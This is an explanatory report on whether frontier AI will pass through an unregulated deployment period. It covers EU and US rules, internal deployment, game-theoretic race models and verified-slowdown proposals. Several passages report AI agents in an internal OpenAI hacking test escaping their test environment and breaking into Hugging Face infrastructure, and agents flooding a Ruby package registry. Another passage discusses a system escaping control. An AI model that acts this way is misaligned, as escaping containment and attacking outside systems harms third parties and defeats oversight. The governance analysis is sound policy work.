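# Whether AI will pass through a "wild west" period of unregulated deployment, and what would follow

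## What an unregulated period of AI deployment means

An unregulated period is one in which companies deploy powerful artificial intelligence (AI) widely while no government enforces binding rules made for it. Writers often call this a "wild west". Whether such rules exist matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people fear an unregulated period because a disaster could happen before anyone has the authority to prevent it. Others would welcome one because lawmakers who act before they understand a technology can block its benefits and guard against the wrong dangers.

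In the definition, "binding" excludes voluntary frameworks, which are policies a developer publishes, and can rewrite, on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. "Made for it" leaves general law in place. Someone who writes scam emails with a chatbot still commits fraud, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that many foreseeable harmful uses of AI are already illegal. But the law professor Solove (2026) complains in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* that AI "evades rules that apply to nearly everything else". Both can be right, because criminal law reaches the person who misuses a model but does little about the developer who built it, and liability law mostly applies only after someone has suffered harm. Developers also have less reason to fear a lawsuit if they could never pay for the damage, which may be the case for the worst accidents.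 Solove quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### What people mean by "wild west"

People use the phrase "wild west" loosely. TechRadar's *Everyone is wrong about AI regulation* applies it to the internet of the early 1990s, when officials chose not to regulate a technology most of them barely understood. SecurityWeek's *Can AI be Meaningfully Regulated, or is Regulation a Deceitful Fudge?* applies it to AI in an article about governments rushing to regulate, so there it can hardly mean that nobody is making rules. People use the phrase for at least four different situations.

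In the plainest sense, "unregulated" means that no rules exist. In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company chose to give it only to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objected that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing it widely. That may have been too strong, since the US government used export controls in June to block access by non-citizens, according to the CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework*. But the United States had no federal law on frontier models to use instead.

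Rules can also exist and go unenforced. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since 2025. The European Commission could not inspect those models, restrict access to them or fine their makers until 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission might still not use these powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first test of enforcement, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

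Other rules miss the most capable systems. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report safety incidents only when they involve a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, predicts that more efficient training will soon let models below this threshold outperform today's best. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to report that a foreign state has stolen a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) unless the theft causes death or injury.

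Finally, rules differ between countries. CSIS compared nine frameworks, from US state bills to the EU's code of practice and a set of company pledges. They largely agree that the developer of a frontier model should write and publish a safety framework, assess the model's risks and reduce them. They disagree on which models and harms to cover. The American bills define catastrophe by high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, while the EU also counts violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. These differences matter more for AI than for most products because anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A developer can release such a model where the rules are loosest, and people everywhere else can then run it.

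These situations need different remedies. Missing rules need a legislature, unenforced rules need a regulator with the staff and will to act, badly aimed rules need redrafting, and differing rules need some kind of agreement between governments. A period is unregulated in the full sense if rules are either missing or unenforced. If the rules have gaps, it is unregulated only for the systems they don't cover, and if rules differ between countries, it is unregulated in some countries and not in others.

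### Use inside the developer

"Deployment" is also ambiguous. It usually suggests release to customers, but a developer can keep a model in-house and use it there. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that only people and systems within the company that built the model can use it. A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale may never apply to such a model.

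An incident in July 2026 showed why this is a practical worry. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. LawAI puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, of which 700 took part in the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI says it did not intend to release. OpenAI reported the incident to EU regulators, but LawAI thinks it probably had to do so because another model was involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released to the public during the incident. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident. OpenAI filed no formal report about an earlier incident, in which its agents flooded a registry of software written in the Ruby language with hundreds of packages. A Commission spokesperson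 confirmed this to Euractiv, whose *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The law firm Weil advises that it generally doesn't, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that internal models are exempt. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four readings of the Act that would cover internal use. It also examines the objections, of which the exemption for scientific research is especially complex.

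Even a law that clearly covered internal use would be hard to apply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal systems may change faster than released ones, so a one-time check becomes outdated, and that regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that developers may run internal models with fewer safeguards and less testing than the ones they sell, though it calls this speculative because outsiders see so little. Strict rules on release, without effective rules on internal use, give a developer a reason to keep its strongest model in-house. Apollo Research regards automated AI research, in which a company's models help to build their successors, as one of the most consequential internal uses.

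### The alternatives to an unregulated period

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), openly favour one of the four and think that AI on its present course is likely to end in catastrophe. The scenarios are useful even to readers who reject that premise.

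In the light-touch scenario, private companies keep developing AI with limited government intervention. Chief executives and boards make the main decisions. The government may require better security against theft, and may buy AI services much as it buys from defence contractors. MIRI's *Summary* of the work described this as close to the situation in April 2026. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because they find it hard to imagine governments standing back once AI affects the balance of military power. They consider three ways it might end well: one country gains a decisive lead and imposes controls on everyone else, defensive technology becomes good enough to contain misuse, or the great powers sign an agreement they can verify. They argue that all three depend on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) being fairly easy.

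A US national project would put the American government at the centre of AI development, possibly in one organisation like the Manhattan Project. It would aim to reach superintelligence (AI far better than human experts at everything) before any rival, and to keep others from getting the technology.

The great powers could hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A country that pushed AI development too far could expect cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, the destruction of its data centres. This would work only if each side could see what the other was building and act before the other gained a decisive advantage.

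The paper favors an international halt. Governments would first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, including close monitoring of advanced chips. They would then probably use it to impose a moratorium that might last decades.

An unregulated period most resembles the light-touch scenario, but a light-touch government could still impose binding rules, such as compulsory security standards or inspections. A national project might tightly control one secret model while leaving publicly sold chatbots unregulated. An unregulated period could also lead to any of the other three scenarios by frightening governments into it. Barnett and Scher call their scenarios illustrative and expect the actual outcome to mix them.

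Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated control over it is. In one fictional ending, a company publishes an open-weight model with safeguards, and governments see no reason to intervene. Then a group of researchers removes the safeguards. After a wave of hacking, the US, the EU and China ban the publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already released. The story illustrates how a law can end an unregulated period without undoing the damage, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

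### The Collingridge dilemma

That problem is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily steer a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to say where. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. Many effects appear only when people use a technology at scale and rearrange their lives around it. This also makes the technology harder to control, because those people, and the firms that sell to them, now have an interest in keeping things as they are.

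Readers draw opposite lessons from this. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach wants "upstream" governance, before a technology becomes entrenched. The technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) cites Wallach to disagree with him. Collingridge had little faith in better prediction and recommended choices that people can reverse later.

Some dangerous technologies are controlled, so the dilemma can't be literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines the cases that went well. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. In nuclear power and civil aviation the risks are hard to calculate, but operators are few and competent, and they build precaution into equipment and routine. The article puts AI among the hard cases because the term covers many different activities, so lawmakers can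 easily regulate the wrong ones, and because small technical advances can take a product outside the legal definition. California's computing threshold looks vulnerable to such advances.

AI's risks are poorly understood, but the means of controlling it are better than the word "dilemma" suggests, at least for now. Just Security notes that frontier models depend on specialised chips from a handful of firms, which gives governments a way to control them. In that respect, AI is closer to nuclear power than to the smartphone. Each release of a capable open-weight model weakens that control.

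### What the disagreement is about

Three terms recur in arguments over an unregulated period. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. MIRI uses "warning shot" in much the same sense, and cautions that a calamity may come without one.

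There are four main views. Some people think competition between companies and between countries makes an unregulated period likely, because whoever holds back loses ground. Others think governments will end it early, because powerful AI matters too much to security and public safety to be left alone. Some prefer a lightly regulated period because it brings benefits sooner and lets lawmakers learn before they legislate. Others stress that the norms and incidents of the early years will shape whatever rules follow. A person can hold more than one of these views, and might, for example, expect competition to produce an unregulated period and also welcome it.

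Much of the disagreement starts with whether rivals can restrain themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to go slowly is worth little unless somebody can enforce it, while in a trust dilemma it may be enough if each side can check on the other. So people who look at the same two companies, or at the US and China, can make opposite forecasts because they disagree about which dilemma the rivals face.

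Earlier technologies offer some evidence of how quickly regulation follows harm. A long delay matters more when the technology changes within months. The kind of harm that comes first also matters, since a single dramatic accident may prompt a legislature to act when years of scattered injuries did not.

A third dispute is over whether people can recover from early mistakes. According to the UCLA article, society put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulation began to clean them up, and this pattern counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime can be reversed. The worry with AI is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes difficult or impossible to reverse once it is established. The dispute is also about values, because two people who agree on the odds of an irreversible disaster may still disagree about how many years of medical or economic progress they would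 give up to lower those odds.

Delaying regulation could lead to better rules or make rules harder to pass. Waiting gives lawmakers real incidents to learn from, but it also gives the industry time to win customers and political allies who will resist the rules. People disagree about whether lawmakers will learn faster than the industry gains this support.

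## The view that competition makes restraint unlikely

A company that spends six extra months testing a model gives its rivals six months to win over its customers. If every company reasons this way, they will all test less than they would like to. A government can solve this problem at home, because its laws bind all the companies in the country. But governments compete too, and one that slows its developers may lose the lead to a country where its laws don't apply. Those who argue that competition will lead to an unregulated period therefore expect that companies will not restrain themselves and that governments will not force them to.

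### A race between teams

The argument about companies goes back to a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model assumes that this AI will transform the world.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

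A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That point can easily decide who wins when μ is small, but differences in capability usually outweigh it when μ is large.

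Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach one gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

The simplest case is the one where no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because a rival's AI would avoid disaster with probability s, and the team loses e when that happens. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. The team's own AI is also riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or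 zero if μ is at least as large as en.

The formula shows why more teams and more enmity both raise the danger. An extra team lowers each team's chance of winning, so a reckless team is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. Enmity makes losing to a rival worse.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it must cut its precautions far enough that the runner-up has no reason to try to overtake it. With a gap of Δ between the top two, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, again up to 1, so a close race is dangerous.

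With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams can become more reckless when they know where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know has to allow for the possibility that it is well ahead, in which case recklessness would only endanger a win it was already going to get. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

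However, more teams can make the race safer when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Full information can also be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if each team knows every team's capability and 78% if each knows only its own.

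In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies can now compare their released models on public benchmarks, which brings them much closer to full information. It is harder to say what μ would be for today's companies. If computing power and talent mostly decide who leads, a few weeks of skipped testing won't change the result, and the model predicts little danger. It predicts a great deal of danger if several companies are almost level and each can pull ahead by testing less.

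### Two countries and two games

This model assumes that everyone races. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, ask when a country would want to race. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster but puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, since it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first, while a country that accelerates alone has a better than even chance. Acceleration also puts both countries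 in danger from misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war between great powers, which the model represents as a single shared loss.

An illustration with invented numbers shows what follows. Let A be 10 and B be 4, and give a lone accelerator a 90% chance of being first. If an accelerated system arrives first, both sides bear a cost C. Two countries that hold back can then expect 7 each, halfway between 10 and 4. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, minus 0.9 × C for the 90% chance that its riskier system wins. One country's expected payoffs look like this:

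| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if C = 2 | Payoff if C = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | Hold back | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerate | Hold back | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Hold back | Accelerate | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5 | 2 |

When C is 2, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, getting 7.6 instead of 7 if the rival holds back and 5 instead of 2.8 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 7 each if both had held back.

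When C, the size of the shared danger, is 5 and nothing else changes, the countries face a trust dilemma. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because it then gets 7 rather than 4.9. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it then gets 2 rather than 0.1.

RAND's general rule is that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared cost, where x is the chance that a country holding back still beats one that accelerates. That product is the extra reward a country can expect from accelerating alone, which is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 in the illustration. RAND subtracts the cost from both countries' payoffs whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one wins, so a lone accelerator would get 7.4 or 4.4 rather than 7.6 or 4.9. The game therefore stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 2.4 instead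 of about 2.7, but the conclusion is the same.

All these quantities are expectations, so leaders who think an AI catastrophe is far-fetched will behave as if C were small and race, even if they are wrong. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the risks and rewards alike, but acknowledge that real governments may not. If only one government fears catastrophe, it may want to play a trust dilemma while its rival plays a different game.

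Countries also choose repeatedly. In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. A country that cheats gains for one round, and then its rival accelerates for good. This threat can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both countries earn more before AGI arrives by developing steadily than by racing, and that AGI is probably still many rounds away. As AGI looks closer, countries have fewer future returns to lose, so the threat of retaliation weakens. If that is right, a deal is easiest to make while AGI still looks distant, though few leaders see a need for one then.

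### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept these beliefs for the sake of argument, but conclude that anyone who holds them should be very afraid of a race.

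Part of the fear is that the race could lead to war. Such a decisive weapon would undermine nuclear deterrence, so a rival that saw it coming might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Better security would make it harder for the rival to steal the work and keep up, but would also give it more reason to attack. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own country's survival if it escaped control. It could only gain such an advantage by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the project avoided these dangers, the few people in charge of the system would have as much of an advantage over their fellow citizens as over the enemy, so a race that Americans entered to protect democracy could end democracy in their own country.

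In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman claim that a large first-mover advantage brings a large shared cost with it. They say that if the prize is big enough to be worth racing for, the danger is big enough to make mutual restraint better. Abraham and colleagues treat the advantage and the cost as independent, so RAND's model can produce either game, and they leave the link between the two for future work.

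They also conclude that the worse the shared danger, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back, so inspections don't have to catch every possible violation. In the illustration, at C = 5, a country does better by holding back as long as it thinks there is at least a 48% chance its rival will too. At C = 3 it would need to be about 88% sure, and at C = 10 only about 18%.

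This argument depends heavily on what governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly seek to survive, in which case a country has no reason to gamble on superintelligence once it knows its rival won't. But a government that wanted to dominate the world might still race after its rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes that democracies can use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

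Their own example also shows how fragile restraint can be. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will build it.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, instead questions how much a country would gain by winning the race. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the outcome it wanted, so even a large lead in AI might not let it dictate terms to China. Mateusz also found little sign, as of early 2025, that China's leaders were seeking that kind of dominance. They seemed more interested in particular uses of AI. If so, the reward for coming first is smaller than advocates of a race believe, and a smaller shared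 danger would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. But Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could provoke the very Chinese programme it was meant to counter.

Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors can hardly tell military from civilian uses and AI will spread through both. They are hopeful only about controlling superintelligence, which they expect to require enormous data centres that other countries can see. So even if they are right about the trust dilemma, companies could still deploy very capable AI for years without binding rules.

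Competition also works differently for everyday harms. In RAND's model, both racers bear the shared harm, but when criminals use a chatbot for fraud, the victims bear most of it. Dasdan (2026) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that if each actor suffers only a small share of the harm it causes, and that share shrinks as the number of actors grows, the temptation to go ahead grows. Human extinction is different because it would harm everyone. This suggests that competition is most likely to defeat restraint where the harm is ordinary and falls on outsiders.

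### How competition weakens the rules

A government could still force its companies to bear these costs. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) explains why many governments have been reluctant to do so. Their reasoning, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," is that a country should remove rules that slow its developers, win the AI race, and then set the rules from a position of strength.

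He cites plenty of American evidence. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Companies used the same argument in submissions to the government. Google asked for a national law that would override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security.

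The evidence from China is more mixed. In 2023 China dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services before release, but it kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict rules on content. Beijing apparently gave up some controls because it feared falling behind, but kept the ones it cared about most. That counts against a strong version of the competition view, which holds that no government in a race can risk having any rules.

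Abiri himself thinks it is a mistake to give up safety rules for a lead in AI. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained this way soon disappears. He also argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and that weaker oversight makes countries less secure because dangerous capabilities spread to everyone. He thinks the idea persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

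If leads disappear within months, moving first brings little advantage and governments have misjudged the competition they are in. But Abiri's evidence is a stronger argument against racing for ordinary commercial leadership than against racing for a decisive advantage, the case that worries governments most. A lead of a few months might be enough for a decisive advantage if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors in that time, and Katzke and Futerman say such an advantage would require a sudden leap of that kind.

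*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that better summits and clearer principles won't produce an international agreement, because the main players want different things. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it sees no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' trained parameters and training methods. Smaller countries worry about losing access to the technology and hesitate to impose strict rules.

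Regulators are also short of money and expertise. Chatham House contrasts the €1 billion the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act with industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Most regulators cannot test a frontier model themselves and have to rely on what its developer tells them. During negotiations over the Act, France and Germany, whose companies hoped to compete, successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for general-purpose models.

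Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or a visible loss of control. They don't welcome this prospect, and they want governments to prepare for it with draft treaties, ways to shut models down and emergency powers for the public institutes that test AI. They say past crises have often produced rules, but not reliably good ones.

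Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They cite the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new banking rules. But the fact that agreement followed a crisis can't show that agreement would have been impossible without one. Abraham and colleagues mention nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where rivals accepted limits because they recognised a shared danger.

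The deadlock also concerns international rules, and national rules could end an unregulated period. The European Commission has gained the power to inspect general-purpose models since the paper appeared in March 2026. Turbov (2026) adds in *Beyond the AI arms race* that Western policymakers who focus on the United States and China overlook the cooperation forming in many smaller forums. However, countries in these forums are working together to apply AI to common problems and are not demanding uniform regulation. Their cooperation may build trust, but it doesn't bind frontier developers.

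### What companies have done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to stop under certain conditions even if its rivals carried on. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, later held this decision against the company. The competition view predicts that companies will find such promises hard to keep, and Anthropic abandoned its own despite an unusually strong reputation for caution.

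The decision doesn't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because a company that holds back alone loses in both. In a prisoner's dilemma, accelerating is always the better choice, and in a trust dilemma, holding back alone is the worst outcome. A promise to stop if the other leading developers verifiably stopped would be more informative, because a company in a trust dilemma should be glad to make it, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would want to break it as soon as its rivals complied.

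Other conduct looks more like restraint. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies were holding back models far more capable than any they had released. More than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group of outsiders, or stop training stronger models. Neither company had announced plans to do any of these.

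Both companies were giving up revenue, which is hard to explain under a crude version of the competition view, in which every company must release its best model at once or lose its market. They may have acted partly out of caution and partly because the US government had begun to control some releases.

But in these models, developers compete to build AI systems, and withholding a release doesn't slow that down. A developer can use an unreleased system for its own research, and may even gain an advantage if its rivals have nothing as good to work with. Keeping future systems in-house would reduce public access without reducing this competition. Of the options that staff discussed, only ending training would count as holding back in RAND's sense, and it would put a company at the greatest disadvantage if its rivals kept training.

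Secrecy about AI systems might also make the race a little safer, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that know less about one another usually take fewer risks. That benefit disappears if each company hears that its rival has something extraordinary in the laboratory but can't find out how good it is, because each may then assume the worst. The model doesn't cover this case, since its teams either know their rivals' capabilities exactly or know nothing about them.

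### The main reply: a verified agreement

Rivals who race because they can't trust each other might stop if they could check that the others had stopped too. The most detailed proposal based on this idea is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 subtitled *Plan A*. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, but it presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to make it safe.

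Development would continue during the "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it could work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. The two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. They would then track down the existing chips. Most sit in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would help locate many of the rest. Each country would keep nearly all its chips at sites that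 the other could inspect, with equipment that monitors what the chips are doing. That equipment doesn't exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one or two years to develop.

The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could find about 98.5% of the chips. Each would have to assume that the other had hidden the remaining 1.5% for a secret project. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan is meant to finish in about that time.

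In RAND's terms, this builds trust and can also turn even a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, without changing how dangerous anyone thinks AI is. A cheater with 1.5% of the chips is unlikely to get there first, so it has much less to gain by accelerating alone.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, report that he now wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, a lone accelerator would be less likely to be first. In the illustration, if its chance fell from 90% to 60%, at C = 2 it would expect 6.4, less than the 7 it could get by holding back. The usual case against regulating first therefore depends largely on whether China can keep advancing without American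 work to build on.

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons to think China would agree to the plan: it has many of the same fears about rapid change, and it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts Beijing by letting Chinese companies see American research and catch up, and that Washington is likely to reject it for the same reason. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as a way of holding China down. Inspectors can verify that both sides are keeping an agreement, but the two governments would still have to settle who should be ahead under it.

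This is a serious objection, and the simple models leave it out. In RAND's model, the two countries are identical and there is only one way to hold back. Real negotiators would have many possible agreements to choose from, each favoring one side, and they could fail to settle on one even if both sides preferred almost all of them to a race.

An agreement would also have to last. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years. Better algorithms would make an agreement on AI even harder to maintain. Once someone can train a dangerous system on the kind of hardware a university owns, counting the chips in large data centres will no longer be enough to check compliance.

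Those who proposed Plan A put the probability that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did. The low estimate offers some support to the competition view, because they have thought hard about how to prove that view wrong. The remaining 80–95% includes outcomes other than an unregulated race, since governments could regulate at home without a treaty, or could seize control of AI development and race each other under strict rules.

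### What would settle the matter

The view that competition makes restraint unlikely depends partly on whether being first brings a lasting advantage. If rivals keep catching up within months and the leader gains nothing permanent, racing brings a smaller reward than governments now assume. If one developer uses its own AI to pull steadily ahead, the view becomes much more plausible, at least until the danger of such a lead frightens everyone.

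Leaders' beliefs about the danger matter just as much. The United States and China could move from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma without any change in technology if their governments became convinced that an accelerated system might destroy them both. Each would also have to know that the other was convinced.

The most direct test would be for a leading government or company to make a serious offer to stop at a stated point if its rivals did the same and let inspectors in. Refusal would not be conclusive, since a rival might object to the terms or fear for its secrets. But if the terms didn't favour either side and inspectors could check compliance without exposing those secrets, a rival that still refused would probably be doing so because it wanted to win.

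An unregulated period could also end without any such offer, if a country with leading developers imposed rules that slowed them while its competitors did not. The EU's AI Act is a poor test of whether competition prevents this, because Europe has few frontier developers and had little to lose. American state laws on safety frameworks are also a weak test, since a developer can publish its plans for managing risk without slowing down much. The claim that competition rules out restraint would be hard to defend if the United States made its frontier developers delay valuable models until they had shown them to be safe, and kept doing so while Chinese companies caught up.

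## The view that governments will not leave powerful AI alone

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Some writers had predicted, while companies were still releasing models more or less as they liked, that no government would let private companies control for long a technology on which its military power depends. Both restrictions fit that prediction, though neither lasted a month.

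### Why a hands-off policy might not last

A government can tolerate private arms makers because it decides who may buy their products. By default, it has no such control over an AI company that sells to anyone with a credit card. If the company's model can find security flaws in every major operating system, a foreign intelligence service can subscribe to it, criminals can try to steal it, and the company can refuse to let its own country's army use it as the army wishes. Officials who notice this will want to control who gets the model, and they can do so through export rules and military contracts.

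Barnett and Scher know of no "credible story" in which their light-touch scenario, with its limited government intervention, could last. They expect governments to intervene because of AI's effect on military power, terrorists' use of it, and the danger of losing control of it. They do see one strategic advantage in staying hands-off, which is that China would find a few competing American companies less alarming than a military project. A government could therefore decide to hold back. They leave open which capabilities a government would insist on controlling alone, and when those might arrive.

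In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence, because he thought it absurd that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He thought the government might work with AI companies much as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without having to buy them.

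This makes the prediction hard to test. Barnett and Scher count ordinary defence contracting as part of the light-touch scenario, while Aschenbrenner might count a close version of it as a government project, so the same arrangement could be evidence for or against the view. A government might also take control of a model to use it sooner rather than to make it safer.

### The United States in 2026

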